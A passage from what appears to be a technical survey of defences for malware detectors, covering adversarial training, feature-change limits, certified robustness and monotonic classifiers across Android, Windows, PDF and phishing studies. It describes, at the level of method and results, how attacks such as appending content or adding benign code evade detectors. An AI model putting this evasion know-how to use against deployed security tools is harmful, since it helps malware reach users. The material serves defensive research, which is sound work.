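APG tends to choose the same few additions, so the detectors were trained on only a narrow range of altered apps. REPLICANT explores more combinations while it learns, and training on its examples gave better average protection against both attacks, including the one not used in training. This fits the PDF results, where training on a feature-space attack with a wide range of changes protected against more attacks than training on EvadeML did.

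Variety in the training did not protect detectors against additions they had never seen. McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with half of the available code additions held back. The REPLICANT attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the defender's half of the additions, but 91.3% of the time with the full set. The held-back additions were also code from benign apps, so the detectors had not learned to resist added code in general. Gimenez and colleagues address this problem differently, by building on classifiers whose malware score cannot fall when content is added.

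In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) varied the data, features, model and training settings of Android detectors. They found that realizable examples help preserve accuracy on ordinary files but improve robustness only under some conditions. Training worked better with compact feature sets that had few zeros, if the model and the attack suited each other. Using a larger number of altered examples could also improve robustness, whereas in the Windows experiment no number of feature-space examples was effective.

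Bostani and colleagues suggest that simple linear models may forget what they learned from earlier attacks as they adjust to new ones. The result for one of the two linear detectors in the REPLICANT study is consistent with this, since both attacks still succeeded almost every time after it was trained on APG. They succeeded about half the time against the other, a variant designed to be more robust. After training on REPLICANT's examples, each linear detector let through only about 10% of the attacks, so a linear model can benefit if the examples are good enough.

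They also recommend measuring improvement relative to the detector before hardening. In the earlier experiments, the yes-or-no version of PDFRate resisted EvadeML on every file both before and after feature-space training, so a reader who saw only its final score would credit the training with protection that the detector already had.

Hardened detectors can also lose protection when they are updated to keep up with new software. McFadden and colleagues tested Android detectors over three years, with monthly updates on 400 newly labelled apps. REPLICANT's average success rate was 19.4% against hardened detectors updated only on ordinary apps, compared with 0.1% against those never updated. Including altered apps in the updates reduced the rate to 0.6% and kept nearly all the benefit of the updates for ordinary detection. REPLICANT's strategy stayed fixed throughout the test, so an attacker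 who also adapted could do better.

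## Limits on feature changes that follow cost and file structure

Adversarial training worked best when the modelled changes resembled an attacker's. A defender can apply the same idea to certificates by replacing the epsilon-ball with a set of changes that reflects what attackers can do. The set is still bounded, so a verifier can cover all of it, but some features may change much more than others. Someone has to set the limit for each feature, and new attack tools can make those limits wrong.

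### Separate limits for each feature

The simplest approach gives every feature its own limit in each direction. If feature j may fall by at most lⱼ and rise by at most uⱼ, its allowed values are

xⱼ − lⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ xⱼ + uⱼ.

The L-infinity ball is the special case in which every limit equals ε. Setting both of a feature's limits to zero holds it fixed, as Tong and colleagues did with conserved features. Setting only lⱼ to zero gives an add-only rule, which lets the feature rise but not fall. The allowed region is then a box that is not centred on the original program.

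Verifiers that accept an interval for each input can handle this box without modification. The exact test for a linear model also needs only a small change, since each feature's limit in the harmful direction replaces ε. The smallest margin is

m(x) − Σ wⱼlⱼ − Σ |wⱼ|uⱼ,

where the first sum covers the positive weights and the second the negative ones.

In the three-feature example, the original file scored 0.62, and the high-entropy share had a weight of 2.0. Suppose the attacker can lower this share by adding content but cannot remove imports or add the benign-looking component. If the defender's box lets the share fall by up to 0.20, the lowest score is 0.62 − 0.40 = 0.22, and the file gets a certificate. If the box lets the share fall by up to 0.40, the lowest score is 0.62 − 0.80 = −0.18, which is the score of the doubled file that evades detection. Both boxes have the right shape, but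 the first is too narrow to include the doubled file. The right width depends on how much content an attacker is willing to add, which the defender cannot learn from the detector.

Add-only rules suit yes-or-no features that record what a program contains, because an attacker can often add material without disturbing the malicious code. *More Is Never Less* (2026) tests Android detectors against attackers who can only add features. For Windows programs, an add-only rule on imports leaves out attackers who have the source code. The rule also fails for features such as the share of a file taken up by a given byte value, which can fall when the file grows.

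### Rules that connect features

A box still lets features move independently. Constrained feature spaces add rules about which combinations are possible. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* defines the space X_Ω as all vectors that satisfy every rule in a set Ω. A rule can fix a feature, restrict its type (for example, to whole numbers) or relate several features by a formula. An attack in this space looks for the nearest vector in X_Ω that gets the wanted label. The corresponding robustness test covers

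{ x′ in X_Ω : D(x, x′) ≤ ε },

where D is the chosen distance.

Rules can only remove vectors from the ball. They therefore reduce false alarms but cannot correct false assurance about a working variant outside it.

The distance limit is still necessary because every benign program also satisfies the rules of its file format, and without a limit the test would require the detector to call all those programs malicious. The reachable set is smaller than X_Ω, the set of vectors that some file could have, because it contains only those that an attacker can produce from a particular piece of malware.

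Experts have to write the rules for each feature set, and some rules last longer than others. The rule that a file cannot have more writable sections than total sections holds whatever tool the attacker uses, but the rule that imports cannot be removed depends on what attackers can currently do, so it may stop being true.

Recent malware work still checks results outside the constrained space. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android benchmark with separate tracks for altered feature vectors and altered apps. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* accounts for related features by dividing the 2,381 EMBER entries into groups of about 50 and blanking out whole groups when making altered copies of a file. Its certificate still covers feature combinations that no file can have.

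### Limits based on an attacker's costs

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets the limits of the lopsided box by cost. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, considering money, lost malicious function and the risk of attracting attention. The lower the cost, the further the feature may move in that direction. The two directions can differ greatly in cost, since it is easier to remove a digital signature from malware than to add one from Microsoft.

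The method trains ensembles of decision trees, which classify an input by comparing its features with thresholds. For each possible threshold, the algorithm finds the training examples that an attacker could move across it within the limits. It assigns each of these examples to whichever side makes the split worse, then chooses the threshold that gives the best split after these assignments.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on links posted by Twitter spammers, not on malware. They used 25 features and 126,802 test examples. They measured robustness by calculating the lowest-cost change that would evade each detector. The cost is a weighted sum of the feature changes, with higher weights for higher-cost features. The table uses one of their four sets of weights. A cost of 1 corresponds to moving one negligible-cost feature across its whole range.

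| Training | Accuracy | False alarms | Average cost to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.009 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.070 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.109 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.133 |
| Cost-based limits of 0.03 to 0.09 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.090 |

The cost-based detector was better than the first L-infinity detector on every measure. The other two L-infinity detectors were harder to evade, but they raised far more false alarms.

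The L-infinity detectors used an older training algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cost ratings. On four general datasets, where both algorithms used an L-infinity ball, the newer one increased the distance needed for evasion by 1.25 times on average. The cost-based limits in the table are all at least 0.03, so the cost-based box contains the whole ε = 0.03 ball. Training against a larger set normally raises false alarms, but here they fell by half, so the newer algorithm probably explains much of the improvement.

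In Chen and colleagues' main result, their best detector cost 10.6 times as much to evade as the ordinary one. This figure comes from another set of weights, which treats high-cost changes as impossible. The researchers chose the cost ratings by reasoning about spammers' expenses, such as renting servers, and did not measure what spammers pay. If one of the changes treated as impossible became cheap, evasion could cost much less than reported.

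Wider limits did not reliably help either. In the group of detectors that included the best one, the limit for negligible-cost features ranged from 0.08 to 0.32. The cost of evasion first rose from 0.099 to 0.106, then fell to 0.034 at the widest limit, where the false-alarm rate was 9.62%.

### Limits estimated from data

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, describe a more general set:

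‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the feature vector, p selects the distance, and Ω is a matrix of weights (not the set of rules above). If Ω is diagonal and the distance is L-infinity, feature j can change by at most ε/Ωⱼⱼ in either direction. With nonzero entries off the diagonal, how far one feature can change depends on how the others change.

One choice of Ω gives the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where the covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. If two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, raising both by 1 gives a distance of about 1.03, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives about 4.47. The set therefore allows larger changes when they follow the correlations in the data, although it doesn't forbid other changes.

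Erdemir and colleagues also tried weights that let a feature move further if it is strongly related to the label or has more influence on the classifier. Neither property measures how hard the feature is for an attacker to change, and malware may be unable to change a highly influential feature at all.

In the malware experiment, neural networks were trained on EMBER features with L2 versions of these sets and tested on 9,000 evasive Windows files. The attacks added bytes without changing what the programs did. The table gives the share of these files that the networks still detected, for three average sizes of the changes used in training.

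| Changes used in training | Size 1 | Size 11 | Size 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | 83.3% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Limits from the covariance of benign files | 85.9% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| Only features that the attacks change | 86.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |

Without adversarial training, the network detected 73%. Even equal limits on feature changes helped in this experiment. They did not help in Dyrmishi and colleagues' Windows experiment, which used a random forest and a different attack. Using the covariance added at most 2.7 percentage points at any size tested, while knowing which features the attacks change added up to 7.4 points.

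That knowledge came from the attacks used in the test. Erdemir and colleagues observed that these attacks changed only byte counts, byte-entropy counts and section information, so they allowed only those features to change in training. They present this as the best case for expert knowledge. The training would not cover a tool that altered imports. The test also favours unequal limits because one group of evasive files targeted a network trained with ordinary L2 changes, and none targeted the networks trained with unequal limits.

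The PDF network used PDFRate's 135 features. It resisted EvadeML on 11.1% of files after ordinary training, 87.4% after training with equal limits on feature changes, and 92.9% after training with limits based on the covariance of benign files. This agrees with Tong and colleagues' finding that feature-space training works well for this feature set.

Estimating limits from data spares experts from rating every feature, but the data show how existing files differ, not what an attacker can change. A new editing tool can make a change easy long before the dataset reflects it.

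Erdemir and colleagues calculated certificates only for Twitter spam. For the same network and ε, they certified 34.7% of spam accounts over the ordinary set and 80.2% over the set based on covariance. The sets differ in shape and size, so the higher figure does not mean that the detector is safer. The second set may only leave out more of the changes that would fool the detector.

### Budgets and the cheapest change

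A box lets an attacker change every feature by the full limit at once, whereas a budget limits the total cost of the changes. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) applies such a budget to phishing websites. Its dataset, published in 2015, describes 11,055 sites by 30 features, with each feature marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The modelled attacker can only move features towards legitimate. A change that takes up to a day costs one unit, and one that takes several weeks costs four.

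Allagan and colleagues searched for the lowest-cost evasive change for each detected site in the test. The median cost was 2 for all four classifiers, from a simple linear model to large tree ensembles, although their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. Between 78% and 96% of the changes involved three features. The researchers conclude that a better classifier cannot compensate for influential features that can be changed at low cost. They prove only that if a certain share of sites can evade detection through one change at the lowest cost, at least that share has an evasion cost no higher than that. The evidence that the share is large comes from the experiments.

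They also varied the costs of changing features. Doubling the cost of the easy changes doubled the median cost of evasion, but doubling the cost of the hard ones made no difference because attackers didn't need them. Another test used only eight features, most of them hard to change. The median cost stayed at 2 because one of the eight recorded whether a site had a trusted security certificate. Such certificates once took money or effort to obtain, but free ones are now available, and attackers could use them to evade the whole detector.

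When the researchers made the hardest changes impossible for this smaller feature set, 17–19% of sites could no longer evade the tree ensembles within the budget, but every site could still evade the linear model. Ruling out some changes can therefore help only if no remaining changes allow a site to evade the classifier within the budget.

### Distance between PDF trees

A limit based on file structure does not require an estimate of how hard each feature is to change. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) bases its limit on how a PDF stores its contents. A PDF consists of objects that refer to one another, and the shortest paths from a root object to every other object form a tree. The subtrees directly under the root hold parts of the file such as the pages, the metadata and the action to perform when the file opens.

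The subtree distance between two PDFs is the number of these top-level subtrees that differ. Adding one page or a thousand gives a distance of one, because all pages belong to the same subtree.

Chen and colleagues used Hidost's binary path features, of which their dataset had 3,514 in 42 top-level subtrees. A change to the metadata subtree can alter at most 4 features, and a change to the pages subtree at most 1,195. With PDFRate's features, adding pages could raise the page count to the largest number the system can store and affect many other counts. Subtree distance is useful for verification only if the feature mapping confines a change in one subtree to a known group of features.

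They defined robustness separately for insertions and deletions:

- **Insertion:** the classifier must still call a malicious PDF malicious after any additions within a given number of subtrees.
- **Deletion:** the same must hold after any deletions within a given number of subtrees, including partial ones.

Deletion matters because it can take little effort. Many PDF readers ignore the field that gives the length of embedded data, so malware authors can remove the field without breaking the file.

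For insertion into one subtree, the verifier checks an add-only box, in which every feature in that subtree that is 0 can take any value from 0 to 1 and all other features stay fixed. Each PDF has one box for each of the 42 subtrees, which makes 143,472 boxes for the 3,416 malicious test PDFs.

Within a distance of one, an attacker can make any change to the features in a single subtree. The pages subtree alone has up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of features, a number with 360 digits. The other 2,319 features must keep their original values, so an attacker who adds pages cannot also change the metadata.

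Many of the allowed combinations would not work as malware. An insertion might add part of a script without the entry needed to run it, and a deletion might remove the exploit. Including these combinations only makes a proof of robustness harder to obtain.

### Training and verified accuracy

To train a classifier for these properties, Chen and colleagues minimised the sum of two losses:

loss(θ, x, y) + the largest loss(θ, x′, y) for x′ in the allowed set.

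Ordinary adversarial training estimates the second term by running an attack, which may miss the worst case. Chen and colleagues computed an upper bound on that term, using the same kind of intervals and linear formulas that verifiers use. If training makes this bound small enough, no allowed change can alter the verdict.

The table gives the share of malicious test PDFs for which the detector is proved robust to each kind of change. Chen and colleagues call this verified robust accuracy, which is certified accuracy measured only on malware.

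| Training | False alarms | Deletion, 1 subtree | Deletion, 2 subtrees | Insertion, 1 subtree | Insertion anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 1 subtree | 0.15% | 98.51% | 87.47% | 0% | 0% |
| Upper bounds, 1 subtree | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Upper bounds, 1 subtree and insertion anywhere | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

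The third classifier had an accuracy of 99.74% on ordinary files. Its average over the first three kinds of change was 92.27%, the paper's main result. It wrongly flagged about 15 of the 2,698 benign test files, compared with about 2 for the ordinary classifier, an eightfold increase in the false-alarm rate. Covering insertion anywhere raised the number of false alarms to about 51. At that rate, a service that scans a million benign PDFs a day would wrongly flag nearly 19,000.

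An attack limited to insertions in one subtree failed against the second classifier on 84.6% of files, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of them. The classifier's true robustness could therefore be between 0% and 84.6%.

Some of the proof figures are probably too low. Another classifier, trained only for insertion anywhere, had proofs for 99.21% of files against insertion anywhere but only 91.86% against insertion in one subtree. Any file that withstands insertion anywhere must also withstand insertion in one subtree, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first.

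### Attackers who change more than one subtree

The file format determines what counts as a subtree, but the defender chooses how many subtrees may change. That number is a poor measure of effort, because replacing thousands of pages counts as one change while small edits to the metadata and the pages count as two. EvadeML can already edit several subtrees, so its users have no reason to limit themselves to one.

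Certificates for separate changes also do not cover those changes made together. A file may be certified against one insertion and against one deletion, yet evade detection after both, because each certificate covers only a single edit to the original file.

Chen and colleagues tested attackers who ignored the limits. An improved version of EvadeML eventually evaded the third classifier with every malicious PDF in the test, but it had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary classifier. The training had made evasion harder even for attacks the certificates did not cover.

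The same classifier caught none of the 250 files made by Reverse Mimicry. These attacks start from a benign PDF, but the certificates cover only changes to malicious PDFs. The fourth classifier, also trained against insertion anywhere, caught 50.8%. An attack designed for this classifier's defences had still failed on 44% of files after three weeks.

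## Detectors whose score cannot fall when content is added

A certificate for a limited set of changes stops applying once an attacker exceeds the limit, as EvadeML did with the PDF classifiers. A defender does not need a limit if the detector uses only features that the attacker can raise but not lower, and if it is monotonic, meaning that its malware score never falls when a feature rises. Such a detector will still catch a file it has caught before, however many changes the attacker makes, because none of them can lower the score.

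A linear model is monotonic when none of its weights is negative. The smallest margin over a lopsided box is m(x) − Σ wⱼlⱼ − Σ |wⱼ|uⱼ, where the first sum covers positive weights and the second covers negative ones. If features cannot fall, every lⱼ is zero, so the first sum is zero. A monotonic model has no negative weights, so the second sum is zero too. The smallest margin is then m(x), the file's own margin, however large the upward limits uⱼ are.

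### Replacing a share with an amount

The three-feature detector had the score 0.2a + 2.0h − 0.5d − 1. Adding inert content to double the malicious file's size evaded it by halving h, the high-entropy share. If the original file was one megabyte long, H, the amount of high-entropy content in megabytes, is 0.80 before and after the doubling, so a detector that uses H instead of h gives the file a score of 0.62 both times.

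The flag d still has a negative weight, so an attacker who can add the benign-looking component can lower the score by 0.5. Dropping the flag leaves

score = 0.2a + 2.0H − 1,

which no addition can lower. An epsilon-ball test would still fail this detector at ε = 0.4, because the ball contains a vector with H = 0.40 and a score of −0.18. An attacker who can only add content cannot produce that vector.

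This protection can cause false alarms. A benign ten-megabyte installer with a = 0.10 and two megabytes of compressed data has a high-entropy share of 0.20. The old detector scored it −0.58, but the new one scores it 3.02 and wrongly flags it. Any threshold high enough to let the installer through would also let through the malware, which scores only 0.62.

### Early monotonic detectors

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues judged which way an attacker could easily change each of about 200,000 binary features of Windows programs. They discarded features that an attacker can easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They redefined others so that easy changes could only switch them from 0 to 1.

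| Information | Cheap change for an attacker | Feature used |
|---|---|---|
| Imported functions | Import more | 1 if the program imports the function |
| Number of file operations | Perform more | For each power of two, 1 if the count is at least that high |
| Packing | Start using a packer | 1 if a tool detects any packer |
| Signature from a trusted company | Remove it | 1 if the signature is missing |

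About 100,000 features remained after half were discarded. Incer and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on VirusTotal records from 2011 to 2014 and tested them on scans made after the training period. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier with all the features. They call this difference the "cost of security". It includes the effects of both monotonicity and discarding features, which they did not measure separately. They ran no attacks. The guarantee follows from the classifier's construction and their judgement of what attackers can easily do.

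Such judgements can be wrong. Microsoft describes attackers who impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and the LockerGoga ransomware, which carried a valid signature. Incer and colleagues reduced this risk by trusting only well-known companies that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. An attacker who obtained a signature from one of those companies could still lower the score.

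A defender can use a monotonic classifier alongside an ordinary one. Incer and colleagues built a combined detector that flags a file if either classifier does. It caught 73% of malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, nearly as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotonic classifier caught 56%, and none of the changes listed as easy for an attacker can hide those files. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, so those files could still evade detection.

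Microsoft added monotonic models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, citing this work. The monotonic models caught less malware overall than its ordinary models, but one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else had caught. Microsoft used another model to combine the models' outputs. This preserves the guarantee only if an ordinary model's low score cannot outweigh a monotonic model's alarm, a condition that Incer and colleagues' simple rule always meets.

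How much monotonicity reduces a detector's performance also depends on the data. The monotonic trees in Chen and colleagues' PDF study averaged 99% accuracy, with false-alarm rates below 2%. These results are far better than Incer and colleagues', but the PDF collection was small, and the ordinary network also made very few errors on it.

### Non-negative neural networks

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to detectors that read raw bytes. They trained a version of MalConv, resetting any negative weights to zero after each training step. When they appended an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious files, 95.4% of the files evaded the ordinary MalConv and 0.6% evaded the non-negative version.

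A repeat of the test used a linear model that records which six-byte sequences a file contains. Adding the 41 most benign-looking sequences let every malicious file evade the ordinary version of the model. None evaded the version with non-negative weights, because adding a sequence could not lower a file's score.

Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 94.1% to 89.4% for MalConv and from 95.5% to 91.1% for the linear model. Most of the loss came from missed malware. MalConv's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while its precision stayed about the same.

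The 0.6% should have been zero, and Fleshman and colleagues traced it to padding. MalConv pads every file to a fixed length with a special value. Because malicious files in the training set tended to be smaller, the network had learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious. Appended content, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and so removed evidence of malice, which could lower the score even though the weights were non-negative. The researchers proposed training the network so that padding contributes nothing.

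Fleshman and colleagues also write that a neural network needs non-negative inputs and weights only at its last layer. That condition is too weak, because a new feature can lower the values that reach the last layer. *More Is Never Less* tested an Android detector with only its last layer restricted, and APG, the attack that chooses code additions separately for each app, evaded it every time. With every layer restricted, APG never succeeded. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which classifies programs by their function call graphs, became robust to added code only when both parts of its network had non-negative weights. The *Mal2GCN* paper also cites later studies that evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending content.

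In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) began with a network that had only non-negative weights and took yes-or-no features, then relaxed the weight restriction to regain accuracy. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonicity to logs of a running program. Each new log line can raise the estimated probability of malware but cannot lower it, so harmless-looking activity cannot cancel earlier evidence, and the detector can raise an alarm before the program finishes.

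### Robustness as an ordering of programs

Gimenez and colleagues state the reasoning shared by all these detectors in general form, using their ordering of programs. In this ordering, P ≼ P′ means that an attacker with a list M of transformations can turn program P into P′. Every program satisfies P ≼ P, and if P ≼ P′ and P′ ≼ P″, then P ≼ P″. Many pairs of programs are unordered because neither can be turned into the other. If the attacker can turn P into P′ and back again, then both P ≼ P′ and P′ ≼ P hold.

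In this notation, a classifier f with threshold τ is robust if, for all programs with P ≼ P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that P ≼ P′ always implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), meaning that no feature falls, and that f is monotonic. Then for any program that the detector catches,

τ ≤ f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)),

so the detector also catches every variant. Distance plays no part in the proof. In terms of the reachable set, the certificate covers every vector whose features are all at least as high as the original program's, and the condition on φ ensures that all reachable vectors are among them.

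The result covers only the transformations in the list M. If a transformation that lowers even one feature is added to M, the condition on φ fails and the proof no longer applies, though the detector may still be robust.

### Whether every robust detector has a monotonic form

Proposition 2 is a converse, intended to show that monotonicity is more than one defence among many. It states that for every robust classifier f there are functions g and h such that

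f(φ(P)) = f(h(g(φ(P)))) for every program P,

and f∘h, the classifier that applies h and then f, is monotonic. Here g turns the original features into new ones, and h turns the new features back into a vector that f can read.

The equation by itself requires no robustness. For any classifier, g can be the score and h can return some vector with that score. The useful part is a further property in the proof: the attacker's changes should never lower the new features. For this, Gimenez and colleagues rank vectors by score and infer from robustness that

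P ≼ P′ implies f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).

This doesn't follow from their definition, which protects only the verdict. If the threshold is 0, a transformation can lower a program's score from 5 to 2 without violating the definition, because the detector still catches the program.

The step is valid if the verdict is used as the score. Let v(x) be 1 if f(x) ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. Robustness then means exactly that v(φ(P)) ≤ v(φ(P′)) whenever P ≼ P′. A detector that uses v(φ(P)) as its only feature is monotonic, gives the same verdicts as the original, and has a feature that the attacker cannot lower.

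In this form the proposition is true, but it provides no way to build a detector, because computing the new feature already requires a robust one. It shows only that a monotonic detector on suitable features can produce any set of robust verdicts. *More Is Never Less* at one point cites the result as proof that robustness to additions requires a score that never falls, but later correctly describes such a score as a stronger property than keeping the verdict.

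### Tests on hand-picked and EMBER features

Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER's feature set with a set of 40 features. They chose the 40 because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to lower. Examples are the number of sections, the total entropy of a section and the number of imported functions. They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs and tested on malware from 550 other families.

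To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The table shows the share of files on which every attack failed, along with the AUC (area under the ROC curve). The AUC is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | 40 features: AUC | EMBER: AUC | 40 features: resisted | EMBER: resisted |
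|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 0% |

On the 40 features, both monotonic models resisted every attack, as Proposition 1 predicts. The ordinary network did too, although no proof guarantees it, so this test cannot distinguish guaranteed robustness from luck. With no successes on 200 files, the true success rate of the same attacks against the ordinary network could still be about 1.5%. A longer search or a different attack might also defeat it, whereas the monotonic models are safe from every attack that cannot lower a feature's value.

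This greatly reduced the monotonic network's AUC, which was 69.0% compared with 89.9%. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, which let through 3 of the 200 files and separated malware from benign programs much better.

On EMBER's features, the monotonic models' scores can still fall when content is added, because the addition can lower many of the features, including byte shares and hashed slots. For example, dropping the flag d from the original three-feature detector leaves 0.2a + 2.0h − 1, which is monotonic, but the doubled file still scores −0.18 and evades it.

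Monotonicity can make dilution more effective. When added content lowers a byte's share, an ordinary network's score may rise, but a monotonic network's score can only fall or stay the same. This probably helps explain why the monotonic network resisted dilution on fewer files than the ordinary one, although Gimenez and colleagues did not test this explanation. The difference between monotonic and ordinary boosted trees was only three files.

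### Learning features that attacks cannot lower

In their system ERDALT, Gimenez and colleagues try to learn features that attacks do not decrease, using examples of those attacks. Each example gives a vector δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P), the change that the transformation T made to the features φ(P) of a program P. ERDALT passes the original features through a linear layer L, which computes weighted sums, and then through a monotonic network. Training penalises L whenever L(δ) has a negative entry.

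For example, suppose an attacker can replace a call to one function with a call to an equivalent one. The first function's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1, so the attacker may be able to evade a monotonic classifier that uses the separate counts. If L adds the two counts, the sum does not change, so the detector can still use it as evidence.

Proposition 3 states when this gives a guarantee. Suppose the set of all possible changes δ is finite, training includes all of them, and L(δ) ≥ 0 for each. If n transformations turn P into P′, the total change is δ₁ + … + δₙ. Because L is linear,

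L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0.

The learned features therefore cannot fall, and neither can the monotonic network's score.

EMBER's features don't meet these assumptions in practice. How much appended content changes a byte's share depends on the size and contents of the original file, so one transformation produces many different changes. Side effects also vary between programs. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as only empirically robust, since its protection depends on the attacks in its training data.

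Each defence learned from 1,033 altered programs. The main alternatives to ERDALT were adversarial training and a simple form of feature selection that discards every feature whose value fell in any of the examples. The table shows results on EMBER's features.

| Defence | AUC | Resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Network with the linear layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Network with monotonicity only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
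| ERDALT, with both | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest, adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Random forest, feature selection | 95.2% | 100% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, feature selection | 86.7% | 100% |

The linear layer accounts for much of ERDALT's improvement. Monotonicity alone reduced robustness, but it increased robustness after the linear layer had combined or removed the features that attacks could lower. Feature selection with a random forest did better than ERDALT on both measures, but it discarded many byte and string features that ERDALT kept.

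Adversarial training resisted about as well as ERDALT (the difference between 95% and 96% is two files) and had the highest AUC. A defender who cared only about these eight attacks would therefore choose one of the random forests. But neither forest is monotonic, so neither is guaranteed to resist a new attack, even one that only raises features. The monotonic trees with feature selection are guaranteed to resist any attack that cannot lower the features they kept, but their AUC was 8.5 percentage points below the forest's.

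### The cost in recent Android detectors

A monotonic detector must ignore all evidence that a program is benign, which limits its accuracy. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one, plus others, it must score at least as high, so the detector cannot catch the malware without also flagging the benign app. *More Is Never Less* reports that this problem affects 32% of malware when a detector uses only 10,000 chosen features, but 3% when it uses every text string that the feature extractor finds.

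Its detector, MalSets, therefore reads every string, including ones that first appear after training. A text model turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small network processes each list separately. MalSets then takes the largest value in each position over all the strings. If r(S) is the result for an app with strings S, adding strings o gives

r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S).

New strings can raise these values but never lower them. A final layer with non-negative weights turns the values into a score, so adding strings cannot lower the score. The network that processes each string needs no restriction, so the detector is less limited in what it can learn than a network with non-negative weights throughout.

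The researchers trained the detectors on Android apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating each detector monthly with 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct.

| Detector | Ordinary version, F1 | APG's success against it | Monotonic version, F1 |
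|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 |
| MalSets design, 10,000 features | 42.9 | 97.1% | 35.0 |
| MalSets design, every string | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 |

APG and four weaker attacks never evaded a monotonic version, even when they added up to 100 pieces of code per app. The proof already implies this, so the drop in F1 from making the detectors monotonic is more informative. MalSets lost about a fifth of its F1, while the ordinary neural network lost nearly two-thirds. The monotonic version of MalSets scored slightly higher than the unprotected boosted trees.

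The comparison changes when attacks are common. In another test, APG altered all the malware, including apps in the monthly updates. The ordinary version of MalSets learned from the altered apps and reduced APG's success to 24.5%, but its F1 fell from 48.1 to 36.7. Its F1 fell to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep altered apps out of the sample sent for labelling. The monotonic version's F1 stayed at 38.4 in both tests.

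These results cover attackers who only add content. The researchers excluded removal and obfuscation, although both are feasible on Android. Monotonicity also doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting the training data, for instance by adding malicious features to benign apps.

### Properties verified for all inputs

Monotonicity is a property of the whole classifier, whereas a local certificate applies to one input. Chen, Liao and colleagues argue in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) that security needs such global properties because malware changes over time and attackers can choose inputs unlike any in the test set. They define four properties besides monotonicity, some of which let a classifier use evidence that an attacker can easily fake. In these definitions, F(x) is the score, and a low-cost feature is one an attacker can easily set to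 any value.

- **Monotonicity:** raising a chosen feature, with the others fixed, never lowers F.
- **Stability:** changing a chosen feature by any amount, with the others fixed, changes F by at most c.
- **High confidence:** if the classifier gives at least a probability δ that an input is malicious, changing low-cost features cannot make the verdict benign.
- **Redundancy:** to overturn such a high-confidence verdict, an attacker must change at least one feature in each of several groups of low-cost features.
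- **Small neighbourhood:** if no feature moves by more than ε standard deviations, F changes by at most cε.

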